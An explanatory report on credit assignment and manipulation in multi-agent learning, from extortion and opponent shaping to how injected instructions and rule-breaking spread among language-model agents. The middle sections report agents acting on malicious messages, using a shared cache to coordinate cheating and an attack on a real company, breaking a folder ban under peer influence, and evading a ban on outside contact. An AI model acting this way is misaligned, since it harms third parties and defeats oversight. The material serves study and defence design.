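where χ is the extortion factor. With a factor of 3, X always gains three times as much as Y over the score for mutual defection. X needs to remember only the last round:

| Last round | Chance that X cooperates next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a short proof of why this works. With the probabilities in the table, the expected change in X's rate of cooperation from one round to the next is

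(1/26) × [(X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1)].

For example, if only X cooperated, the payoffs were 0 and 5, so the bracket is −13 and X's chance of cooperating drops from 1 to 1/2. X's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so these changes average zero over a long game. The bracket must then average zero too, which gives the relation between the scores.

If Y always defects, X soon stops cooperating and both earn 1. Y's best reply is to cooperate every time. X still defects in 4 of every 11 rounds, so X averages about 3.73 and Y about 1.91. Y would earn 3 if both always cooperated, but X's strategy prevents that. Press and Dyson also simulated a Y that improved its score in small steps against a factor of 5. In every run, Y ended up cooperating fully, earning 1.59 to X's 3.94, though they didn't prove that this happens from every starting point.

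X can also hold Y's score at any chosen value from 1 to 3, though it can't fix its own score. By changing that value over time, X could reward Y for some arbitrary feature of Y's last 1,000 moves, which comes close to setting Y's credit rule.

If Y realizes that X might change its strategy, Y's one defense is to refuse to cooperate until X asks for less, which lowers both players' payoffs in the meantime. This fails if X has fixed its strategy and no longer responds to Y. Experiments with people have had mixed results. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an early test in which people cooperated only half as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and generosity earned more. The later experiment, published as *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found that extortion earned more when games were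 long and people knew they were playing a computer.

### Extorters against each other

Two extorters do badly against each other. If each insists on three times the other's gain, the only gain that satisfies both is zero, so each earns 1. Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which players copied successful strategies. Extortion did not prosper in populations of more than about ten, because extorters met each other more often as they spread. Extorters did help cooperation get started, because they could replace players that always defected, and more cooperative strategies could then replace them.

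The result changes when the two players come from separate populations, such as hosts and their symbionts, because extorters then never meet their own kind. When the symbionts adapted faster, they gained at first, but in the long run the hosts learned to extort them and took more than 90 percent of the surplus. An extorter has to adapt slowly, because a fast learner would have an incentive to stop cooperating altogether once its partner always cooperated. In a team of learning agents, the member that updates least often may therefore be best placed to steer the others.

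### Adding the other agent's learning to the gradient

Opponent shaping turns this kind of influence into a training method. An ordinary learner, often called a naive learner, improves its policy as if the other agents' policies were fixed. LOLA, a method from 2018, assumes instead that the other agent is about to take a learning step. If V₁ and V₂ are the two agents' expected rewards, θ₁ and θ₂ are their policy parameters, and α is agent 2's learning rate, agent 1 follows

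∂V₁/∂θ₁ + α × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the extra term, the first derivative measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy. The second measures how much agent 1 can change the direction in which agent 2 learns.

Suppose writer C earns 1 from each survey that A delivers, each survey costs A 0.5, and C gives A a share x of the earnings. If A delivers y surveys a day, C earns y(1 − x) and A earns y(x − 0.5). C's ordinary gradient for x is −y, so with that gradient alone, C learns to cut A's share and A learns to stop surveying. The extra term adds α(1 − x), where α is the learning rate. With a share of 0.4, 0.1 surveys a day and a learning rate of 1, C's gradient becomes −0.1 + 0.6 = 0.5, so C raises the share. Once the share passes 0.5, A learns to deliver more surveys and both benefit. C would do best with a share barely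 above 0.5, and nothing in the formula favors the share of 0.75 that would split the gains equally.

When members move simultaneously, difference rewards don't prevent this kind of steering. A member still learns in the same direction as it would under the team reward, and its teammates can still change that direction.

When two LOLA agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that this surprised the researchers, since independent learners had kept defecting. But LOLA has to know the other agent's learning rule, and it looks only one update ahead. In the survey example, if A delivers one survey a day at a share of 0.6, C's gradient is −1 + 0.4 = −0.6, so C cuts the share, even though A will start to withdraw once the share falls below 0.5.

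M-FOS (2022) uses a longer time horizon by treating a series of games, with the other agent learning between them, as one long game. An outer agent chooses the policy that an inner agent will use in the next game, and tries to maximize total reward over the series. M-FOS doesn't need a formula for how the other agent learns.

### The same method can help or exploit

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted this idea to language models. Two copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small model, played games by writing a single letter. The naive learner updated after each 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, and its prompt included a count of all earlier outcomes in the series. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0. In the stag hunt, both players earn most by hunting a stag together, but a player who hunts one alone gets nothing.

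| Game | Two naive learners, each | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper gets 6 for mutual cooperation | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The shaper helped its opponent whenever mutual cooperation was also best for the shaper. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, it hurt its opponent more than extortion can. An extorted player still earns more than it would by refusing, but this opponent earned 0.10 and had not learned by the end of training that it could earn at least 1 by always defecting. Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave a naive learner extra information about past rounds, but it did not become a shaper, so the longer training horizon seems to matter.

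Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained the learning rule itself, using small networks instead of language models. Their rule, DUOS, uses only its own payoffs and the moves in each match. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, DUOS averaged 3.96 and the naive learner it played averaged 0.90. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 percent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 percent. They then replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start. The naive learner cooperated in only 14.1 percent of rounds, so the steering came from how DUOS's policy changed over time and not from its final policy alone.

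Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 99.8 percent of the final rounds, largely because 40 percent of its initial training was against itself, with both copies credited with their average score. Shapers without such training did poorly against each other. For example, M-FOS and a successor called SHAPER earned 1.42 and 1.35 when they played each other.

Fixed extorters stay at 1, but extorters that keep learning can do better. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found that agents that took others' learning into account first learned to extort naive learners, then moved toward cooperation when they met each other. Cooperation required both kinds of opponent. In groups without naive learners, everyone kept defecting.

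Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that an agent can be steered while its weights stay fixed. They trained small sequence models, which choose each move from the history of the game so far, against many different fixed strategies. The models learned to work out an opponent's strategy and adapt to it within a single game. A new agent then learned to extort a frozen copy of one of these models by exploiting this adaptation. When two such extorters trained against each other, they became cooperative. Agents that were told whom they were facing, and so had no need to adapt, ended up defecting.

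Language models also adapt to the text in their context, so a team of models with frozen weights may still be open to this kind of steering. However, Weis and colleagues tested only small models in one game.

### Training language models to reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used shaping as a defense. Ordinary reinforcement learning made every language model they tried greedy, even those that had started out cooperative. They replaced it with Advantage Alignment, which avoids LOLA's expensive second derivatives. It scores agent 1's action at step t as

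A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k), summed over earlier steps k.

A₁ and A₂ are the advantages, which measure how much better than usual that step's actions turned out for each agent. The discount γ gives recent steps more weight, and β sets the strength of the extra term. The result resembles tit-for-tat, because training encourages actions that help agent 2 when agent 1 has done well lately (the sum is positive) and actions that hurt agent 2 when agent 1 has done badly.

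The hardest test was a game in which two players divided ten coins per round. Each player privately held a rock-paper-scissors hand, and the two hands together determined which player valued each coin at 10 and which at 1. Each player sent the other one message before proposing a split.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
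| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with unconditional cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The last row shows that these agents also took some advantage of partners that never retaliated. Piche and colleagues then trained new agents against fixed opponents. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to win coins partly by lying, such as by claiming that scissors beat rock. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate, because no other strategy earned a higher reward.

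The defense isn't reliable yet. Two of eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and all three runs with Olmo, another model family, broke down. Training also requires access to the other agent's advantages, which a hostile member could falsify. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the original small-network result on the prisoner's dilemma in any of six runs, though they had no released code to work from for that experiment.

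### One member that refuses to average

A manipulator needs no model of its teammates' learning if they copy part of their credit signal from it. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied agents that each receive a private reward but want to maximize the team's average. Each agent keeps an estimate of the average reward and of the long-run value of each state. At every step, it does the following:

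1. It adjusts its estimates using its own reward.
2. It sends them to its neighbors.
3. It replaces them with a weighted average of its own and its neighbors' estimates.

The attacker skips the third step. Suppose four honest agents start with an estimate of 0, the attacker keeps its estimate at 10, and all five are connected. After one round of averaging, the honest agents' estimates are 2, then 3.6, then 4.88, and they eventually approach 10. Learning from their own rewards only partly protects the honest agents. If this learning moved each of their estimates a tenth of the way back toward 0 before each round of averaging, the estimates would settle at about 7.1. In the standard algorithm, the learning steps shrink toward zero over time while the averaging continues at full strength, so the honest agents' estimates still converge to the attacker's.

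Figura and colleagues proved that an attacker can make every agent optimize the attacker's objective. The proof assumes a single attacker, linear estimates and a network that is connected on average. The attacker can also invent the reward it claims to receive, so in principle it could teach the others almost anything.

Their simulation showed a milder form of capture. Five agents on a 6×6 grid each had a target square. All of them reached their targets when there was no attacker, but when there was one, only the attacker did. The attacker's reward depended on its own distance from its target and on collisions, so all the others could learn from that reward was to keep out of the attacker's way. A reward that depended on where the other agents went would have tested whether the attacker could actively steer them.

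*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021) is follow-up work on a repair. Resilient consensus methods generally have each agent ignore the most extreme values it receives, as a trimmed mean does. This requires a well-connected network. When each honest agent has at most one hostile neighbor, the network is connected well enough if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with three or more neighbors outside that group. Five agents meet this condition if they all communicate with each other, but not if they form a ring, because each then has only two neighbors and may ignore both.

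Even in a suitable network, trimming changes what the team learns. The agreed value stays within the range of the honest agents' values but is no longer guaranteed to be their average. An honest agent whose reward differs sharply from the others' may lose its influence, and nobody can check whether its unusual report is true because rewards are private.

In other defenses, the agents or the system learn which members to trust. In *Multi-Task Federated Reinforcement Learning with Adversaries* (2021), an attacker tried to push shared policy parameters away from the consensus. A defense that varied how often each agent communicated greatly reduced the effect, though it misclassified one honest agent early in training before correcting the error. In *Peer Learning* (2023), agents suggested actions to one another and learned from the results whose advice to trust. Groups isolated malicious advisers,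 while honest but weak agents could still help the others.

### Agents that pay one another

Some designers let agents reward each other directly. In *PIMAEX* (2025), an agent rewards its peers for influencing it to reach new states, which is meant to help the group explore. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) lets each agent learn what to reward in others. Cooperation emerged in its experiments, but the paper leaves open how to stop an agent from using these rewards to exploit others.

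Limiting payments seems to help only partly. If B earns 2 more by checking the boundaries than by skipping the check, a limit of 1 stops A from paying B to skip it. But A could pay 1 under each of three names, so the limit has to apply to the total B receives. And when A and B both do the survey, each has a difference reward of 0 for working, so B loses nothing by staying idle and even a tiny payment could decide what it learns.

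Making payers cover their own payments, as in the markets that conserve money, would deter some abuse. It wouldn't deter A if the landowner's bribe were worth more than A's payments to B. A could also stop paying once B had learned to skip the check, and benefit until B unlearned this.

A limit on payments doesn't restrict the influence that members have through their ordinary work. In the prisoner's dilemma, X controlled Y's score without paying Y anything, just by choosing when to cooperate.

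## How instructions and behaviour spread from agent to agent

Language models act on the text they read, and in a team of them, much of that text comes from other agents. A message that changes one agent's behavior can therefore spread to the others through the messages they exchange as they work.

### Instructions and data in the same text

A language model receives its designer's instructions, its teammates' messages and the documents it is working on as one stream of text. Designers can label the parts, and developers train models to give some parts more authority, but the model has no separate channel for commands. This is why an instruction planted in surveyor A's notes can redirect writer C's report.

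C has good reason to trust A, since C can't write the report without A's notes. C may also save the instruction in a memory file and act on it again on a later job, after A's message is gone. An attacker who can reach only A, perhaps because only A reads outside email, can therefore influence C through A.

Early demonstrations such as *Agent Smith* (2024), which spread a harmful image among simulated agents, relied on memories that stored incoming images automatically. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied messages that spread only if agents chose to adopt them and pass them on.

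### When a message keeps spreading

Suppose each affected agent contacts k unaffected agents and changes the behavior of each with probability p. On average it affects

R = k × p

others, and the spread continues as long as R is above 1. If p is 0.25 and k is 6, R is 1.5, and each generation of affected agents is on average half as large again as the last. If k is 3, R is 0.75 and the spread dies out after affecting an average of four agents, counting the first. R also falls as fewer unaffected agents remain, and a message with R above 1 can still die out early by chance.

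The condition matters most in large networks. In a team of six, one affected agent that can message all five teammates may capture the team even if none of them passes the message on.

### Ideas that agents pass on

Papadopoulos and colleagues first tested a team of six coding agents that shared files and could message one another. One agent had instructions to spread an idea and could only send messages. After 30 turns, a language-model judge read each agent's memory file and counted the agent as infected only if the file clearly advocated the idea.

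The ideas ranged from a love of whales to AI dominance over humans. The message about AI dominance spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas generally spread more easily. Infected Gemini agents stopped their assigned work, took steps to preserve the message and discussed how to shut out agents that had not joined. They went as far as sending a command to the cloud system hosting the test in only 1 of 20 trials.

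The second test was a chain of brief meetings between two agents. The agents lost their chat history after each meeting, so a message survived only if an agent had saved it to a file. Some ideas passed through ten meetings but changed. For example, a message about American dominance became one about the type of computer the agents ran on. A hijacker gains little if a message keeps spreading but no longer serves its original purpose.

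Messages that asked for a specific action, such as creating an advertisement or deleting files, lasted better. How well they spread depended on where an agent saved them:

| Where the agent saved the message | Share of infected agents | Infected the next agent | Failed to pass it on | Next agent resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File that becomes part of its own instructions | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
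| Any other file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The success rate is about 50 percent when each case is weighted by how common it was. An infected agent would therefore have to meet more than two new agents for the spread to sustain itself.

Models that resisted one kind of message could still pass on another. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had both resisted the idea of AI dominance, but they passed on requests for actions at about the same rate. Agents with no assigned task were easier to infect than busy ones, mainly because busy agents got distracted and forgot to pass the message on. When the researchers built a small social network for agents, their usual methods produced no message that spread. They also found several attempts to spread such messages on Moltbook, a real social network for agents, but no sign that any had spread very well.

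The most effective defense was to add a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions. It stopped the spread completely in the chain, even against new messages developed to overcome it. Warned agents often persuaded infected ones to remove the message from their files. However, a warned agent might also refuse a legitimate request to pass something on.

### Eight towns and three tests

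A warning helps less if an agent recognizes a dangerous message and acts on it anyway. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes this happening in Emergence World 2, an experiment by the New York startup Emergence AI. Emergence built eight simulated towns with ten agents each. Seven towns each ran on a single model, and the eighth mixed several. The agents had more than 120 tools for talking, voting, running code and moving money.

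Most towns ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21, according to Inc. Russia. The Grok town died out on the fourth day when its agents ran out of energy, so only seven towns faced the researchers' tests:

- *Malicious messages, from day 4:* three waves of messages promised free money and tried to get agents to run harmful code.
- *A false memo, on day 10:* a notice in the town hall's name claimed that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down leading AI systems, including the town.
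- *Leaked notes, on day 13:* a search tool let agents read one another's private notes. Its description openly stated that the notes came from a hack.

None of the seven towns withstood all three attacks, Techno-Science reports. Agents in every town recognized the malicious messages and warned others, but some acted on them anyway. In the Gemini town, one agent identified the attack within minutes, but the town's money still went to the attacker's accounts and internal data reached an outside server. That agent later copied the attacker's style to trick its neighbors out of money, so agents could encounter the fraud without seeing the original message.

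Memory made the attack's effects last longer. In the Mistral town, three agents saved the attacker's code in their long-term notes as useful technical documentation. In the Gemini town, an agent found the attacker's link in an old message and tried to open it again about 46 hours after the attack had ended. The page was already offline, so this did no harm, but a check right after the attack would have missed the risk.

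The correction to the false memo spread less well than the memo. DeepSeek agents worked out in 2 hours and 45 minutes that no such law existed. Over the next five days, agents in that town still referred to the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, including 56 from the agent that had published the correction.

Only the third test had a clear success. In the GPT town, no agent read another's notes, and one publicly promised, within six minutes of the leak, not to search them for blackmail material. In the Gemini town, nine agents ran 185 searches, 140 of them by one agent.

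Emergence ran each town only once, so these differences may be due as much to chance as to the models. It also sells services based on its main conclusion, that protection should be built into the surrounding system rather than left to an agent's judgment, though its data are public. More hopefully, some agents that had misbehaved dozens or hundreds of times a day among copies of themselves almost stopped in the mixed town, where they lived with other models.

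### An attack without an outside hijacker

The harmful messages in these experiments came from researchers, but agents have also spread harmful methods among themselves. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, did this and attacked another company to get the answers. The agents worked in separate computing environments with no direct internet access, but the environments shared a software cache called Artifactory, from which agents could install packages. The agents found a way to use the cache as a message board, where they left notes for each other.

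Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity connected with the board on June 27, and that the staff on call decided not to stop the test. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the cache, which had its own internet access, to send requests to the internet. They shared their methods on the board. Their activity caused an outage on July 4, and OpenAI rebuilt the cache, which also erased the board. The agents later set the board up again.

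From July 7 to 13, about 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack reached the company's production systems. These figures come from Greenblatt's (2026) summary of an independent investigation.

The agents needed no outside hijacker because they were already trying to raise their scores, like the teams that drift toward a proxy reward. The board gave them methods and showed them that other agents were doing the same. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) reports that one agent came to direct hundreds of others, though nobody had appointed a leader. Other agents refused to take part or challenged their peers.

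A message board also lowers the share of readers who must adopt a practice for it to spread. If 1,000 agents read every post, a practice keeps spreading as long as more than one reader in a thousand adopts it and posts about it.

It is still unclear how much the board changed the agents' willingness to break rules. Anderson points out that an agent probably would not have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the 700 out of 1,200 is not an infection rate for ordinary agents. OpenAI had also turned off some monitoring and used models with weakened refusals for this test. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator made them more likely to defer to other agents.

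The problem may extend beyond OpenAI. Anderson also describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs.

### When teammates change course

An experiment by the security company Check Point tried to measure peer influence on its own. Laurmaa, in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, describes an agent on a finance team that needed a file from a folder it was forbidden to open. The correct response was to report the problem and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a board with updates from ten teammates, all of them scripted. Check Point ran each condition hundreds of times:

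| What teammates did | Runs in which the agent broke the rule | Baseline for that series |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the rule no longer applied | 11% | 33% |
| Argued that breaking it would cost less | 9% | 33% |
| Asked the agent to return a favor | 17% | 33% |
| One teammate agreed to the rule, then broke it | 48% | 33% |
| Four did so | 74% | 44% |
| Eight did so | 98% | 44% |

Direct arguments made the agent more careful, but the teammates who changed their behaviour made no arguments or requests. The agent never mentioned these teammates in more than 400 violations, so an investigator who read only its log would miss the likely cause. In about 90 percent of those cases, the agent gave no explanation.

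When the agent did explain itself, it cited an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted. Seeing teammates open the folder may have made that message more believable. If so, the experiment partly measures whether the agent thought the rule had changed, and giving it a reliable way to check the rule might remove much of the effect.

In the main series, each reversal raised the violation rate by about 7 percentage points on average. If the same effect held in a larger team, a reversal seen by 15 undecided agents would cause about one more violation, which is the threshold for sustained spread. But Check Point designed the task so that the agent would break the rule about half the time, and an agent with a firmer starting position might be harder to sway. Check Point also sells a product that blocks this kind of behavior, and Laurmaa's article ends by promoting it.

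### Separate memories and message records

Separating an agent's memory from its instructions should slow the spread. In the chain experiment, agents that saved a message outside their instruction file infected the next agent only 17 percent of the time. At that rate, an infected agent would need to meet about six new agents to sustain the spread, instead of two. But the agents chose where to save the message, and those that kept it out of their instructions may have been less convinced by it. Locking the instruction file in an experiment would test this better. A lock would also prevent an agent from turning a useful lesson into a standing instruction by itself.

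Private memories don't help much if agents still read each other's documents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated networks of 30 people's assistants in which an attack spread through shared files. Each run had 77 to 148 pairs in which one assistant had read another's work, or an average of 2.6 to 4.9 readers per assistant. By a simple estimate, an attack keeps spreading if each infected assistant infects more than one other on average. The attack would therefore have to infect more than 39 percent of readers in the sparsest network, or more than 20 percent in the densest. Cutting off shared files would stop the spread, but agents are usually put in teams so that they can share work.

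A record of where each message came from would help against impersonation. One wave of the malicious messages in the towns appeared to come from a resident, and the false memo appeared to come from the town hall. The record has to stay with the text when an agent copies it. Otherwise, an attacker's code that an agent saves in its notes will later look like the agent's own work.

Such records don't show whether a genuine sender is right. The agent that imitated the attacker in the Gemini town was a real resident, and a credibility score would have lowered its influence only after somebody noticed bad results. Telling agents that a message came from a social network substantially reduced infection in the chain experiment, which suggests that a label can change how much they trust the message. That distrust could also lead them to ignore good advice from the same source.

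### Narrower permissions

Permissions limit the damage a compromised agent can do, but they may not stop it from compromising others. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a study called AgentWorm, which ran 2,250 trials on a widely used agent program with five models. The full attack succeeded in 63 percent of trials. Even if a filter blocked the harmful command, the agent could still keep the attacker's message and pass it on, and it would seem harmless until somebody gave it broader permissions.

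A limit enforced by software is stronger than one written into an agent's instructions. Agents in the Claude town decided to contact people outside the simulation, and they kept to their shared plan through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions. They got replies from four real people before the researchers made outside contact impossible.

The new restriction disrupted the agents' teamwork. They decided that there was no point in continuing, agreed to stay silent and sent each other about 81 percent fewer messages, although their instructions told them to keep working. This happened in a single run, so it doesn't show how often a new restriction would disrupt a team. Software limits can also have flaws. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access but reached the internet through the cache.

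### Fewer links between agents

Reducing the number of contacts lowers R directly. Suppose ten agents work in a line and each passes its work only to the next. If a message has a 50 percent chance of getting through each step, it has about a 0.2 percent chance of getting from the first agent to the last. On a board that everyone reads, it could reach all of them in one step. But useful information also has to pass through every step in the line, and any agent can lose or distort it.

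Papadopoulos and colleagues reduced the links in their coding team so that the infected agent could message only one teammate, which could then message the others. Far fewer agents became infected. However, the researchers had developed the messages in a fully connected team, and they were poorly suited to a second step. Messages developed in the two-step chain survived many steps, so an attacker who knows a team's layout might overcome much of this protection.

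Reducing the links between agents may hurt performance only slightly when the work divides cleanly. Anderson cites an Anthropic test in which a coordinated group looked for security flaws in software, while other agents each searched one section alone. Both sets of agents found similar numbers of flaws for the same amount of text processed. Agents that work alone are less likely to connect findings from different sections, so performance should suffer more when a problem spans several sections.

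A designer also has to find unintended links between agents. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but this failed because they could all write to the same cache.

### Longer tests

A test of one agent alone can't show how its teammates will affect it. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) therefore checks whether an agent that answered correctly on its own gives a wrong answer after talking to another agent. Forged documents supply the wrong answer, but the genuine record stays available, so the agent could still get the question right. This design separates errors caused by the conversation from those the agent makes on its own.

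A test also has to last long enough for stored messages to resurface. In AgentWorm, harmful instructions that reached an agent's startup file survived five restarts in all 90 trials that checked. A test that ended before the first restart would not have found the problem. The paper on the eight towns recommends longer tests for the same reason.

Longer tests don't have to restrict teamwork, but they take a lot of computation. The eight towns used more than 850,000 model calls and almost 50 billion tokens. Running each town ten times to learn which failures were typical would take about 500 billion tokens. With a fixed number of tokens, a designer could instead run many short tests and get a better estimate of how often agents fail in the first few hours. But those tests would miss a failure that happens when an agent reopens a link two days later.

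## Choosing a design that credits fairly and resists capture

Longer tests uncover more failures, but the designer still has to decide how to respond. They can replace the agent that seems responsible, or discard the whole team and copy one that did better. In this and other choices about a whole system, accurate credit can conflict with protection against hijacking.

### Single parts or whole teams

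Classifier system researchers had split over this choice by 1980. In Michigan-style systems, which follow John Holland's work, single rules compete and the whole population forms the solution. *Knowledge Representation in Learning Classifier Systems* (2015) traces the alternative to Smith and De Jong at the University of Pittsburgh. In Pittsburgh-style systems, complete sets of rules compete, and the system copies and recombines the sets that perform best.

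A parasite has less to gain when selection acts on whole sets. In the bucket brigade, P grew rich by taking half of what writer C paid surveyor A. In a Pittsburgh-style system, P has no wealth of its own and spreads only if its set does. A harmless P may survive because the rest of its set does well, but it can't take anything from A.

However, group selection is slow. Suppose half of all teams contain a P that lowers their earnings from 12 to 10, and the designer copies teams in proportion to what they earn. The share of teams with P would take 26 generations to fall below 1 percent. An accurate difference reward would give P a reward of −2 on its first job.

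*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having two levels, with slow selection on real results limiting the errors of a faster learner inside. A firm whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt has one bit of information to divide among what may be billions of decisions. A faster internal measure of success may be wrong, however, whereas bankruptcy is a real outcome. The essay adds that firms can't copy themselves reliably, so good management practices don't spread the way good genes do. Teams of programs can be copied exactly, so group selection should work better on them.

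*Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Bishop, Gallagher and Browne, 2023) compares the two styles on a task in which an agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, using three grid sizes and four levels of slipperiness. The best whole-set system beat XCS, the most studied Michigan-style system, in six of the twelve settings, matched it in two and did worse in four. It won on all three grids when the ice was most slippery. But it needed about 576 million episodes in the largest setting, several orders of magnitude more than XCS, because the researchers gave the systems equal numbers of breeding steps rather than equal amounts of experience.

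That system also gave each rule inside a set its own score, based on the rule's expected payoff minus a penalty for variability. In every setting, it did at least as well as a simpler system that scored only whole sets. This suggests that a designer can combine scores for sets with scores for individual rules, although the two systems differed in other ways too. The comparison included no deliberate parasites.

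Organisms combine the levels as well, because selection between groups doesn't end competition inside them. According to *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation*, cheaters can gain on cooperators until cooperation disappears from a whole population. *Principles of cooperation across systems* notes that even a body made of nearly identical cells needs several layers of checks. These suppress cheating only well enough and long enough for the body to reach reproductive age. A designer who selects teams by their results over one month should expect the same limit, since that selection doesn't work against a member that does its damage in the second month.

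Members of some groups police one another. *The evolution of competition and policing* cites theory and data on wasps showing that policing is strongest where group members are least related. *The Evolution of Collective Restraint* studies policing among plasmids, pieces of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. By analogy, a team of agents from competing companies would need more policing than a team whose members share all their rewards. The analogy is loose, though, because copies of one model can share a flaw that none of them would detect in the others.

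### Who pays for a spare?

Group selection can remove useful spare contributors. In one simulation in *Beneficial laggards*, groups needed a certain number of contributors to defend themselves. When selection acted only between groups, the average number of contributors settled at exactly that minimum, because groups with extra contributors were at a disadvantage.

Difference rewards seem to have the same effect. For the surveying team, the argument goes as follows:

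1. A second surveyor protects the team if the first one fails.
2. When both do the survey, neither changes the payment, so each has a difference reward of 0.
3. Working has a cost, and the designer pays members by their difference rewards.
4. One of the surveyors therefore stops working.
5. The team now has no spare, and anyone who captures the remaining surveyor controls the survey.

The second premise is true only of jobs on which both surveyors succeed. Suppose each fails independently on 10 percent of jobs and C never fails. The team needs B on the 9 percent of jobs where A fails and B succeeds, so B's difference reward averages 0.09 × 12 = 1.08. B adds the same amount to the team's average earnings, which rise from 10.8 to 11.88. If working costs B 1 per job, the average difference reward covers it.

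The argument is much stronger when failures are rare. If each surveyor fails on one job in a thousand, a record of 100 jobs has a 90 percent chance of containing none on which B was needed. B's true average is only 0.012, so dropping B would be correct if a failure cost no more than 12. Dropping B would be a mistake if one failure could ruin the client, or if an attacker could choose when A fails, since the past failure rate would then be a poor guide to future failures.

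A spare surveyor also protects less than it seems to if both surveyors run on the same model and make the same mistakes. If A lies instead of failing, B's survey will reveal that the two disagree, but not which one is right.

The Shapley value pays spares more generously. With the 10 percent failure rate, it gives each surveyor 2.16 and C 7.56. But it can also reward copying, as Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) proved in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*. Their result covers tasks with diminishing returns, in which a member adds less as the group grows. In their example, a member of a group of three adds 3 alone, 2 alongside one other and 1 alongside both. Extending the example to a second copy gives these totals for the member and its copies:

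| Credit rule | No copies | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 | 2.33 | 2.5 |
| Banzhaf index | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Difference reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With still more copies, the Shapley total approaches 3, because one of the copies is almost always the first to arrive. The proof doesn't apply to the surveying team, where a surveyor is worth more once C has joined.

An honest spare and a false copy can have exactly the same effect on every coalition's result, so a formula that uses only those results can't credit one and not the other. Under the Banzhaf index, for example, an honest spare gets credit, but only by reducing the credit of the member it backs up.

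Another option is to pay B a fee for being ready, whether or not the team needs it that day. The designer would have to check that B was ready, perhaps by taking A off one job in ten at random. With these checks, B's difference reward would average 1.2 even if A never failed, which is more than B's cost of 1. A failed check would lose a job, but the designer would learn that B was useless as a spare before an emergency.

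A false copy of A would pass this drill unless the designer removed all of A's identities at once. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that in markets of AI agents, each agent's cryptographic identity be tied to a verified legal owner, even if another agent created it. The designer could then pay one availability fee per owner. This would stop simple copying, but a party could still hide behind a second company, and the verified identities wouldn't show whether two owners' agents run on the same model.

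To keep shared databases clean, the proposal would also charge agents a high fee for adding text that is 95 percent redundant with existing entries, which could discourage spares. A second survey is almost entirely redundant when it confirms the first, so B would pay the most when A was right. According to the proposal, redundancy is sometimes desirable, and setting the fee would require a separate estimate of what information is worth for each kind of problem.

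### When credit buys influence

Giving successful members more say can improve decisions. Suppose three agents vote on yes-or-no questions. One is right 90 percent of the time, the other two are each right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right 79 percent of the time, so the team would do better to follow the best agent.

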